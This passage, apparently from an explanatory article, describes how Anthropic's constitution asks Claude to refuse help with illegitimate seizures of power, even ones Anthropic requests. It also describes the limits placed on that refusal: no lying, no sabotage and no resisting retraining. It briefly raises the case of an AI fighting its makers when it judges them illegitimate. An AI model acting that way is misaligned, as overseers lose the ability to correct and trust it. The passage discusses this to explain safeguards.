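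Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, addressed the same danger in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its model, Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training to describe the values it wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed in the past. Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must never help with the most extreme attempts. If it becomes persuaded that one group ought to have such power, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

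Like Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company highest, so both companies have to worry about orders from their own leaders. Under the constitution, Claude can decline to take part, which makes it a better safeguard than a servant who always obeys, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Anthropic has good reason for these limits, because an AI that fought its makers whenever it judged them illegitimate would be very dangerous if it judged badly. The constitution also doesn't fully apply to some models that Anthropic trains for specialised purposes. Leaders who wanted to seize power could therefore use a different model or train the refusals away, and Claude's refusal would help only if employees or outsiders found out in time to stop them.
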